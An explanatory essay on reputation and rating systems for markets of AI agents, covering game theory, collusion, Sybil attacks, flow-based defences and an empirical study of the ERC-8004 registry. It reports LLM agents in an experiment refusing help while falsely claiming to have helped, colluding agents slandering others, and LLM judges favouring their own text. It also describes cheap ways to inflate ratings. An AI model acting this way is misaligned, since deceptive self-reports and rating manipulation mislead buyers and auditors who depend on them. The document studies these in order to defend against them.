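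Suppose all 100 agents in the market pair up at random each round, and any agent that has been refused refuses everyone from then on. After the first refusal, the defector and its victim both refuse. Let x be the share of agents that refuse. In each later round, a still-helpful agent has a one-half chance of being the recipient, and a recipient meets a refuser with a probability of about x. So x grows by about x(1 − x)/2 a round, and nine rounds later about half the market refuses. With b = 10 and c = 2, for about a dozen rounds the original defector is ahead of what it would have earned by helping. It then falls behind, and from then on it loses about 4 a round compared with helping.

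A threat of this kind works only if the victims carry it out. An agent that has been refused help may do better to keep helping others, because that slows the collapse of cooperation. Kandori's result therefore holds only if players are patient and lose enough by cooperating with a defector. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that patient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain cooperation without the second condition.

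The claim by Zhu and colleagues can still hold in a market with an endless supply of newcomers, where the chain of refusals may never return to the agent that started it. They assume that no pair meets twice, which requires such a supply if the game is to continue forever, because nine agents run out of new partners after 36 games. The claim doesn't follow for a closed market whose members keep meeting. An auditor could find cooperation there without any ratings behind it. If that cooperation broke down, the auditor would see dozens of agents in the log refusing good partners, and all but one of them would have been victims before they refused anyone.

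### When agents describe their own conduct

In a further test, Zhu and colleagues let donors publish a report of their own action alongside the recipient's message. The table compares this test with the main experiment. The last column shows an estimate of how often a claim to have helped was true, assuming that donors who helped always said so.

| Model | Helped, recipients' messages only | Helped, with self-reports | True self-reports | True claims to have helped |
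|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | 86% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | 88% |

Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust to such reports, but three of the eight models mostly stopped helping once they could give their own accounts of what they did. In the first round, one Qwen agent refused to help and claimed that it had, reasoning that the recipient would contradict it but later agents would be unsure whom to believe. LLaMA agents helped 15% of the time and reported truthfully 15% of the time, which is what would happen if they always claimed to have helped.

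The same claim can therefore be almost conclusive evidence or no evidence at all, depending on which model the agent runs on. A buyer who doesn't know the model has to compare the claim with the recipient's message. If agent 17 says it did the work and the recipient says it didn't, at least one of them is wrong, and the buyer has found a trade worth checking.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and helped the colluders less. A buyer has no such experience, and the ordinary agents' higher earnings don't show that the public record was right about anyone.

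Two colluders are an easy case. If every pair met only once, as in the main experiment, the two played only one game together, which gave them one chance to praise each other as recipient and donor. A larger group would have many more chances.

### Praise that leaves things out

An agent can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing what to mention. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents keep reputations for themselves and for others. Each reputation has a score from −1 to 1 and a written description, such as a remark that someone is too self-centred. After an interaction, an agent decides whether to gossip about its partner. Listeners update their descriptions and scores, and agents can cut ties with partners they no longer trust.

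Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game. Cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and continued with it. Agents with good reputations formed close clusters and shut out those that exploited others. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so its results may not carry over to a market where every agent pursues its own gain.

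The agents in RepuNet preferred to share good news. Ren and colleagues present this as a difference from people, but Samu and Takács's participants also sent about twice as many positive messages as negative ones (46% against 23%). They did so even though they cooperated less than half the time. Giardini and Vilone cite research on everyday conversation that found most gossip was neutral or positive, and fewer than 5% of conversations were about malicious gossip.

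Raters who prefer to share good news can distort a record even when every report is true. Suppose agent 17 does careful work in half its jobs, and raters report 60% of the good jobs but only 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 jobs, they report 30 good and 10 bad, so its record is 75% good. The buyer could correct for this if she knew how many jobs went unreported and why. A marketplace could help by publishing the number of completed jobs next to the number of ratings, and by asking for a rating on every job.

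### When a message passes through several agents

In ALIGN, witnesses send their messages directly to every reader, so nobody has to retell them. In other markets, agent 23 might tell agent 60 what it heard about agent 17, and agent 60 might summarise this for a buyer. In RepuNet, a listener already writes a new description and picks a new score after hearing gossip, so a careless summary could change the verdict at either step.

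Suppose each retelling reverses a verdict 5% of the time, whether it was good or bad. After k retellings, the verdict is right with probability

(1 + 0.9<sup>k</sup>)/2.

The report is accurate 95% of the time after one retelling, 80% after five and 67% after ten. A chain of ten honest agents is then less reliable than a single witness who lies a quarter of the time. The students' comments in Sommerfeld and colleagues' experiment suggest that written opinions can lose meaning even faster, since much of the writer's intended tone did not reach the first reader.

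If every summary links to the witness's own words and to the job they describe, the buyer can go back to both, no matter how many agents have retold the message.

### Reading the messages without seeing the games

Zhu and colleagues measured cooperation from the agents' actions, which they could see in full, whereas a buyer sees only the messages. With the kind of data they already have, the researchers could test how well someone in the buyer's position can judge the agents. They would give an outsider only the messages, ask which agents had helped, and compare the answers with the actions. The colluders' false praise would make this test harder and more useful, because an outsider might believe the praise even if the agents did not.

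Public messages also make lies easier to catch. When a Qwen agent falsely accuses a donor, every agent the donor has helped can read the accusation and compare it with its own experience. If agents gossip privately, the donor may never learn of the accusation, and an auditor can't examine it unless the marketplace keeps a copy.

An outsider could have learned little about any single agent in this experiment, even from perfectly truthful messages, because each agent was the donor only four times. An agent that skimps at random on one turn in four still has a 32% chance of getting through four turns without a complaint. To bring that chance below 5%, the outsider would need truthful reports on at least 11 turns.

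## What can raters achieve by colluding?

Now suppose ten agents in the market of 100, including agent 17, collude. They trade with each other constantly and agree to protect each other's ratings. Agent 17 has done 40 jobs, half of them badly, so honest customers would give it 20 good ratings out of 40.

### Praise, slander and silence

The nine other members can each place 20 sham orders with agent 17 and rate them all "good". Agent 17's record then rises to 200 good ratings out of 220, or 91%. Members can return the money by placing orders in the other direction, so rating each other well costs them only transaction fees.

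The group can also attack a rival. Agent 23 has 40 good ratings out of 40. If nine members each buy a job from it for 6 units, receive careful work and rate it bad, its record falls to 40 out of 49, or 82%. Where only paying customers may rate, slandering a rival is more expensive than praising each other because the 54 units go to the rival, although the members keep the work they bought.

Raters can also collude without lying, by agreeing not to rate bad work. Suppose members of the group received ten of agent 17's bad jobs and don't rate them. Its record is then 20 good ratings out of 30, or 67%, instead of 20 out of 40, or 50%, and every rating is true. An auditor can expose sham praise by asking to see the work, and slander by inspecting the work that the group called bad. To detect withheld ratings, she again needs to know how many jobs went unrated.

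The effect of mutual praise also depends on how the marketplace calculates scores. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, treats a link as an endorsement and gives more weight to endorsements from highly ranked pages. Hopcroft and Sheldon note in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008) that a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with a single partner and linking to no other page. Besides looking for traces of collusion, a marketplace could pay raters in a way that makes collusion unprofitable, as Jurca and Faltings propose in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*.

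### Leniency without an agreement

Ratings can be too positive even when raters have no agreement with each other. Until spring 2007, eBay invited the buyer and seller to rate each other after every sale and published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed 700,000 sales in seven countries from 2006 and 2007 in *Engineering Trust*. About 70% of traders left a rating. Both sides rated in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently.

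The table counts the sales in which both sides left a rating. A problematic rating is one that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn.

| | Seller's rating positive | Seller's rating problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's rating positive | 451,227 | 357 |
| Buyer's rating problematic | 3,239 | 4,924 |

Sellers gave a problematic rating to 60% of the buyers who gave them one, and to fewer than one in 1,000 of the others. The timing suggests retaliation, though a bad sale may also leave both sides unhappy. When both ratings were problematic, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers took a median of 0.8 days to leave a negative rating after receiving a negative one from the buyer, and 3 days after receiving a positive one. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had rated second more than 70% of the time, so the seller could no longer retaliate with a rating.

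Agents that rate their trading partners and need good ratings from them face the same risk. Suppose agent 17 does ten of its 50 jobs badly, and eight of the ten unhappy customers praise it anyway to protect their own ratings. Agent 17 then has 48 good ratings out of 50, the same record our buyer saw at the start, even though no agents coordinated.

Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies. The first is blind feedback, in which neither side can see the other's rating before giving its own. The second, which eBay adopted, keeps the ordinary ratings but lets buyers leave additional ratings of the seller, to which the seller cannot reply in kind. The researchers warned against removing reciprocity altogether, because it also encourages traders to report satisfactory sales, and complaints might be over-represented without it.

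Airbnb tested blind feedback in a large experiment, hiding reviews until both sides had submitted theirs. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that this produced more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings. Blind feedback might achieve less among agents that trade with each other every day. An agent whose score drops after a day with only one customer knows who complained and can retaliate in their next trade.

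Letting traders settle disputes over ratings can make matters worse. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) studied laboratory markets in which traders could withdraw negative feedback after a dispute. The option was meant to encourage sellers to put problems right, but traders distorted their ratings strategically and became less trusting and less trustworthy. Buyers who refused to rate strategically limited the damage.

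Standards can also slip over time. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites earlier research showing that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in online ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service. Buyers then have to tell good from bad within half a star, and they can't assume that 4.8 stars means what it did a few years ago.

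Language models have a further source of leniency. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If agent 17 runs on the most common model in the market, its ratings may be inflated even if the raters never communicate. An auditor could test for this by having raters that run on different models judge the same jobs.

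### One owner, many identities

Ten colluders must share their gains, and any of them could betray the rest. An owner who controls all ten identities avoids both problems. These identities, called Sybils, are easy to create wherever anyone can register an agent. Measurements of a live registry suggest that coordinated reviewing is already common. John Douceur showed that a system with no central authority to vouch for identities can prevent Sybil attacks only under unrealistic assumptions (recounted in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026).

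Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no formula can deny Sybils an advantage if it treats all identities alike. Their theorem concerns the rating graph, in which each identity is a point and each rating is an arrow from the rater to the agent rated. A reputation function uses this graph to give every identity a score. The function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the names of two identities swaps their scores. It is non-trivial if it gives two identities different scores in at least one graph.

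The proof works by copying the whole graph. Suppose agent 17 has a lower score than agent 23 in the market of 100 agents. The owner of agent 17 registers 100 new identities, one for each existing agent, and makes them rate each other exactly as the originals do. If agent 60 praised agent 23, copy 60 praises copy 23. The graph now consists of two identical halves with no ratings between them.

Swapping every agent with its copy leaves this graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give each agent and its copy the same score. The owner of agent 17, whose only identity used to rank below agent 23, now also controls copy 23, which ties with agent 23. If agent 23 was the best agent in the market, a buyer who picks at random between the top two has a 50% chance of hiring the copy. With nine copies of the market instead of one, her chance of hiring a copy rises to 90%.

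Registration dates would expose copies made in a single afternoon, but an owner can avoid this by registering identities early and copying ratings as they appear. The attack also doesn't need 100 identities. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect its ranking even if an attacker can add only one identity.

The theorem sets a demanding standard, since a function fails if an attacker can ever improve its own rank. Hopcroft and Sheldon instead try to limit how much an attacker can gain. They score an agent by the chance that a random walk along the ratings reaches it before restarting. The walk restarts with probability 0.15 at each step. If walks are equally likely to start at any identity, Sybils still help a great deal. Suppose the owner of agent 17 adds 900 Sybils that endorse only agent 17. At least 90%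 of walks now start at a Sybil, and 85% of those reach agent 17 on the next step, so its score is at least 0.76. If walks start only from agents that the buyer trusts, the Sybils do not raise agent 17's score.

### Starting from agents the buyer trusts

Choosing the starting points breaks the symmetry the proof depends on. Suppose the buyer has checked work by agents A and B and starts from them. The attacker can copy A and B, but the buyer hasn't checked any work by the copies, and no chain of ratings leads from the real A and B to the copied market, so copy 23 gets no score.

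Colluders usually have some connection to the rest of the market, perhaps because one of them did a good job for an honest agent. Flow limits cap how much they can gain from that connection. Each rating becomes a link whose capacity is the amount of trust the rater extends. An agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer across all paths combined, without exceeding any link's capacity. The table describes a small graph with ten colluders, C1 to C10, and an honest agent H.

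| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A | 20 |
| Buyer | B | 15 |
| A | H | 15 |
| B | H | 10 |
| B | C1 | 12 |
| Each colluder | Every other colluder | 1,000 |

H can receive 15 through A and 10 through B, so its score is 25. Each colluder scores 12, because everything reaching the group must pass through the link from B to C1. Counting ratings would have favoured the colluders, since each has at least nine good ratings and H has only two. The colluders could raise their internal links to a million, or add 10,000 more identities, and each would still score 12.

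A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the buyer to the agent. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow from the buyer to the agent equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Colluders control the links among themselves, but not the capacity of the links that honest agents extend to them.

Maximum flow protects scores better than rankings. Loiseau notes that Sybils cannot raise an attacker's own score under maximum flow, but may still improve its rank. Suppose the buyer trusts agent 17 with 10 and agent 23 with 4, and agent 17 trusts agent 23 with 8. Agent 23 scores 12 and agent 17 scores 10. If agent 17 withdraws that trust, agent 23 falls to 4 and agent 17 takes the lead. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest path from the starting point, avoids this problem.

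A group can also gain in total when each member's flow score is computed separately. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that adding up all the Sybils' scores changes the result. The ten colluders score 12 each, or 120 together, and 100 colluders would score 1,200 together. A buyer who treats each score as a separate spending limit could lose the combined total, although honest agents extended only 12 to the group.

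### How AgentValve shares one limit

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that makes all the colluders share one limit. It builds on Bazaar, by Post, Shah and Mislove, which calculates reputations in online marketplaces from flows over past successful transactions. AgentValve allows a payment only if the links from payer to recipient have enough free capacity, and reserves that capacity until the payer rates the job.

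In the graph above, the buyer pays C3 a price of 6 for a translation. The payment reserves 6 units on each link along the path through B and C1. A second payment of 6, to C7, reserves the remaining units on the link from B to C1. AgentValve would then refuse a third payment to any colluder, so the buyer has at most 12 at risk.

Her ratings decide what happens next:

- If she rates a job positively, AgentValve releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from her to the recipient, worth as much as the payment.
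- If she gives a neutral rating or none before the deadline, it only releases the capacity.
- If she rates the job negatively, it permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link on the path.

If she rates both translations negatively, the link from B to C1 drops to zero, and her own link to B drops from 15 to 3. This lowers H's score from 25 to 18, although H did nothing wrong.

Colluders acting as buyers can attack the system through slander, using false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To do so, they must first pay honest agents and rate them positively, which creates links into the honest part of the market. Zhang and colleagues prove that if paths have at most H<sub>max</sub> links, the trust colluders can destroy is at most (H<sub>max</sub> − 1) times what they have paid honest agents. With paths of up to six links, payments of 12 can destroy at most 60. The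 colluders' net cost may be lower than their payments, since they may have received useful work or a refund.

Zhang and colleagues tested the exposure limit with up to 10,000 Sybils. They compared AgentValve with two other policies, one that raises an agent's spending limit according to its number of positive ratings and one that uses the value of its rated trades. With 10,000 Sybils, both of these policies allowed 10,000 times as much exposure as with one Sybil. Under AgentValve, exposure stayed at the capacity of the links into the Sybil group. This result follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly confirms that the system behaves as designed.

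A more revealing test measured how many ordinary payments AgentValve would reject. The researchers built a trust graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions, then tried 100 payments of up to about $12. With at most ten links per path and eight paths per payment, 50 went through. Another 44 would have failed under any path limits because the graph lacked the capacity. With at most six links per path and four paths per payment, 41 went through.

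On an artificial graph of 8,192 agents with six links each, all 100 payments succeeded under the looser limits and 85 succeeded under the stricter ones. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser as they grow, but a market of specialists might still have few links between specialties even when it is large.

The limit also covers only what honest agents can lose at any one time. If the buyer reports a fraud, she uses up capacity, but if she can't recognise a bad translation before the deadline, the capacity returns and the group can cheat her again. If she mistakenly praises the translation, her exposure to the group rises by another 6. The guarantee requires some starting agents to be honest. New providers can buy an initial link from one of these agents for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a group must pay for every unit of trust it gains this way.

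### What manipulation costs when payments count as ratings

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies flow limits without collecting ratings. It uses 66 million payments made through x402 between March and August 2026, with a median value of one cent. Anduin starts from the providers a buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and recommends providers that those customers also pay.

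Colluders can enter these recommendations only by paying providers that the buyer already uses. They lose only fees when they pay each other, but they don't get back what they pay an outside provider. Ramji and colleagues prove that a colluding provider's score cannot exceed what the group has spent at providers the buyer already uses, however many identities it uses. The proof assumes that the colluders control none of those providers and that no honest customer has paid the provider they are promoting.

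The researchers tested several methods of ranking providers, using 813 buyers who each later paid a provider new to them. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first, and what it would cost to push a colluding provider into first place or the top 25 for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
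| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers shared with known providers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by those shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Plain maximum flow predicts poorly because many providers tie. Amplified flow reduces ties by increasing the capacity of the buyer's links when several other customers use both the known provider and the candidate. Amplified flow predicts about as well as counting shared customers and makes first place cost 23 times as much.

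The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent, but reaching only the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of her spending. The colluders also receive services for their money, so their real loss may be smaller. The main limitation for our buyer is that Anduin predicts whom she will pay, which doesn't show whether the work will be good. A new buyer has no payments for Anduin to start from, so she would get no recommendations.

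### Liars or specialists?

Suppose instead that C1 to C10 are honest agents that translate medical records. They hire each other to check difficult passages, give each other good ratings that are deserved, and have done only one job for an agent outside their field. Their rating graph could be identical to the colluders', including the single link of 12 from B.

Any method that uses only the graph must then treat the liars and the specialists the same way, accepting both or rejecting both. Flow limits have the same problem, since they give all twenty agents a score of 12. They limit what the buyer can lose to the liars, but they also limit how much work she can give the specialists.

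Some defences, such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, go further and try to identify Sybils from the shape of the graph. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, they assume that honest identities are well connected to each other and have few links to the Sybils, so a tight group with only one weak link to the rest of the graph looks suspicious. But honest people often form tight communities with few ties between them, and specialised agents may do the same. If a market has four groups of honest specialists and one ring of liars, all with this shape, four of the five groups that such a method flags will be honest.

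The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* makes its guarantee to every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict, so it doesn't have to decide which group is honest. Members of each group can interact reliably with each other while the protocol limits the damage from malicious or incompetent users. This helps users who make many decisions over time about whom to interact with, but a buyer who needs one medical translation has no history of such decisions to draw on.

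She needs evidence from outside the rating graph to tell the two groups apart. Proof that one owner controls all ten accounts would be a strong reason to discount their ratings of each other, but proof of separate ownership would not clear them, because separate owners can collude. She would learn more from having one translation checked than from another hundred ratings from within the group.

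## What have outsiders found in a live registry of AI agents?

Outsiders can already study one public registry of rated AI agents. It follows ERC-8004, a draft standard for listing and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can download the ratings, see which address issued each one, and trace the payments to and from that address. Outsiders can't see the jobs being rated, because agents do their work off the blockchain.

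### How the registry works

*What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, describes three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what the agent does and how to contact it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Both have run on Ethereum since January 2026. The Validation Registry would let an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work (for example, by running the job again) and publish a score from 0 to 100. The developers withdrew it for rework, and it was still not in the official deployment in September 2026.

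Any address can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The rater submits a number, which can be negative, and may add two tags describing what the number measures. The rating can also link to a file with details, such as proof of payment. Raters can revoke their ratings, and anyone can attach a response.

The registry has no official score. To get an average, a reader has to list the raters to include and can also select a tag.

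Earlier versions of the standard were stricter. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required raters to register and to have the rated agent's permission, which the agent gave when it accepted the job. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site let unregistered customers rate agents, but still required permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version requires no permission and sets almost no limit on the score.

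In *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion thread, a participant had argued that requiring permission inhibits feedback without stopping Sybil attacks. An owner can indeed give permission to its own Sybils, but the requirement also protected agents from strangers, because a rival couldn't rate an agent until that agent had accepted a job from it.

### What the registry held in May 2026

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026.

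| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The registry listed 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings in total, but few of the agents were ready to be hired. More than a quarter of all the agents, 49,187, had the same description, which advertised a trading agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

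On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41%, had no link to a registration file, so a customer couldn't have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an agent's average rating when some raters may be dishonest:

- The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest raters must not be able to move the average wherever they like.
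- Each rating must come from a real interaction with the agent.
- Manipulating the average must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

The registry met none of them. The table shows how raters used the number under five tags.

| Tag | Blockchain | Ratings | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| trade | Base | 2,946 | all 0 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | all 1 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 3 to 100, median 4 |
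| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 65 to 95, median 70 |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 50 to 4,971, median 1,661.5 |

If one rater records a 1 to show that an agent is reachable, another scores its work 95, and a third reports revenue of $1,500, the agent's average is 532. Selecting a single tag doesn't always help, because under "review" some raters seem to have scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100.

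Xiong and colleagues compared the ratings of 159 agents that were rated on two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found almost no relationship between them (a rank correlation of 0.05). If both sets of ratings reflected conduct, agents that scored well on one chain should tend to score well on the other. One reason for the low correlation may be that nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare.

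A single rater can also choose a number extreme enough to outweigh all the others. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Ignoring numbers outside the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but a manipulator could still submit several ratings of 100. If an agent has n ratings that average m, then k more ratings of 100 change the average to (nm + 100k)/(n + k). Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives

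k = n(t − m)/(100 − t),

rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose agent 17 has 40 ratings, half of them 100 and half 0, so its average is 50. To raise that to 90, it needs 160 more ratings of 100. At the median fee for a rating, these would cost 43 cents in total on Base and $8.80 on Ethereum. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs only two more. Among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

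Xiong and colleagues looked for a proof of payment or a link to a task to see whether ratings came from real interactions. They found neither for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BNB Smart Chain. Raters might have been customers who didn't attach evidence, so the researchers also checked whether raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others can't have paid an agent this way, but they may have used a free service or paid in another form.

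Manipulation was also cheap. The median cost of moving an agent's average score past 90 was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base that the researchers could trace payments to, the median had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of manipulation there. Past income is only a rough guide to what a manipulator could gain, and Xiong and colleagues did not test whether a higher score brings an agent more business.

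### Tracing the raters' money

A new address needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it some. If one person controls 50 addresses, their first funds may all come from the same source. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged raters that shared a source. They excluded smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, because these may be shared infrastructure.

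| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some agents had ratings from both flagged and other raters. The flagged ratings raised these agents' averages by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered the averages by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. A campaign of false praise would not lower averages, but the flagged raters may have used a different scale from the others.

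On Ethereum, flagged ratings were most common among agents that had a valid file and offered a service, 81% of which had at least one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that manipulators chose the agents most likely to attract customers. But these agents probably also have the most genuine customers, some of whom the method could have flagged by mistake.

Raters who share a funder don't necessarily share an owner. Suppose 60 strangers buy currency from the same exchange and withdraw it to new addresses. If the exchange pays them from an ordinary account, the rule puts all 60 in one group, because it makes no exception for exchanges. It would also group the customers of a platform that creates addresses for them and sends them money for their first fees. Singh notes that services can pay the fees for their users' reviews, and the later draft on Ethereum's site presents this as a way to make feedback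 easier.

Platforms already handle registrations in bulk for others. One address associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

Different raters can also look like one if they share an address. A later post in the *ERC-8004* thread describes a custodian, a company that holds money for its clients, which uses its own key to sign their payments and ratings. An owner who funds each Sybil from an unrelated source would avoid the flag.

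### What the raters did

The raters' behaviour helps narrow down the explanations for a shared funder. On Ethereum, nine raters with the same funder all rated the same three agents, and each rated each agent more than three times on average. They gave a score of 100 in 80 of their 90 ratings. Nine customers of a large exchange would be unlikely to choose the same three agents out of 32,343 by chance, but nine users of a platform that offers only those three might.

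On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters linked by a single funder issued 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the blockchain's total. In their busiest 24 hours they issued 6,295, or about one every 14 seconds, so they were almost certainly programs. Their purpose is hard to infer from their usual rating, which was 70. They could have been assessing agents automatically or testing software.

The case on Base looks more suspicious. One operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses, each of which gave ratings of 100 to ten agents. Only one of the addresses made any transactions after that. A monitoring service that rates many agents automatically would have no obvious reason to use 80 disposable addresses. The main rule would have missed this connection because it excludes smart contracts. These 800 ratings are also less than 1% of those on Base, so they are weak evidence about the flagged 92.6%.

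*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports similar concentration among the first 10,000 agents, where one address had written 645 of 980 ratings. Liu labels such raters for screening and states that the labels are not proof of malicious behaviour. An auditor should likewise treat a shared funder as a reason to examine a group of raters more closely.

### Are agents rating each other?

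Registered agents seem to issue few of the ratings. OB-David studied Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback and agents rarely rated each other. About 95% of registered agents had never received a rating.

OB-David had asked whether people still drive the system, but the type of account doesn't show this, because either a person or a program can use the private key that controls an ordinary account. An AI agent that never registered, or that rates from an address it hasn't listed, would also count as ordinary. A reader replied to the post that agents might evaluate each other away from the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this could be a significant limitation, especially on Ethereum, where fees are high.

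The registry is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when anyone may rate anyone. It offers much less evidence about how AI agents judge their trading partners, such as whether they excuse justified refusals or give favourable ratings in return for favourable ratings.

### Leaving the filtering to others

De Rossi and colleagues expected outside services to calculate scores and never intended buyers to rely on an average of all ratings. Under the later draft, such services would also judge the raters. The draft warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and says the standard's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format. CryptoSlate similarly describes ERC-8004 as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can calculate their own measures of trust.

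One such service, QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, combines separate scores for feedback, validation, Sybil resistance and reliability. Xiong and colleagues mention another, Helixa, which calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average.

The designers' reply is fair, but outside services that remove doubtful ratings can't supply the honest ones that are missing. If a service drops all the flagged ratings on Base, 87% of rated agents have none left. Telling the buyer that an agent has no usable ratings is still better than showing her "96% good", because she then knows to look for other evidence.

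Xiong and colleagues recommend changing the standard to hide agents that fail a basic test of whether they are live, give each tag a fixed unit and range, and replace the average with a median or another measure that extreme ratings can't dominate. They would also require evidence of an interaction, make influence over a score more expensive as the stakes rise, and limit the combined influence of raters that share a funder or a verified identity. They have not tested these recommendations. They shared their findings with the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back.

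Fixed units would deal with the mixed scales. A median would help less, because agents on Base had only about four ratings each on average. For less than two cents, someone can add five false ratings of 100 to four honest ones and make the median 100. Limiting the influence of raters who share a funder would repeat the flag's mistakes, since 60 strangers who used the same exchange might count as one rater.

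Early on, one participant in the *ERC-8004* thread suggested a financial safeguard in which agents would lock up money to vouch for each other. Another replied that building this in would make the standard too restrictive, and that developers could add it separately.

### Growth since May

Later figures show a much larger registry with the same weakness. ASPERN, a commercial data service, reported 941,317 registrations in October (*Overview*) and 2,358,039 at the start of December 2026 (*rating changes*). The December total covers more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues studied. ASPERN described the two totals differently, so part of the increase may come from a change in how it counts.

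By December, ASPERN had read 911,582 ratings, and ten addresses had written 34% of them. Of the 236,802 agents with ratings, 92% had exactly one rater. An auditor can't measure agreement or look for shared errors when an agent has a single rater, so those methods could apply to at most 8% of the rated agents. Many of the listed services also seem to be unreachable. ASPERN contacted 2,088 of the hosts that agents had listed, and only 279 answered successfully.

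### Matching payments to ratings

Outsiders found suspicious patterns in public records, including an address on Base that had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They had more trouble establishing whether a particular rater was a customer.

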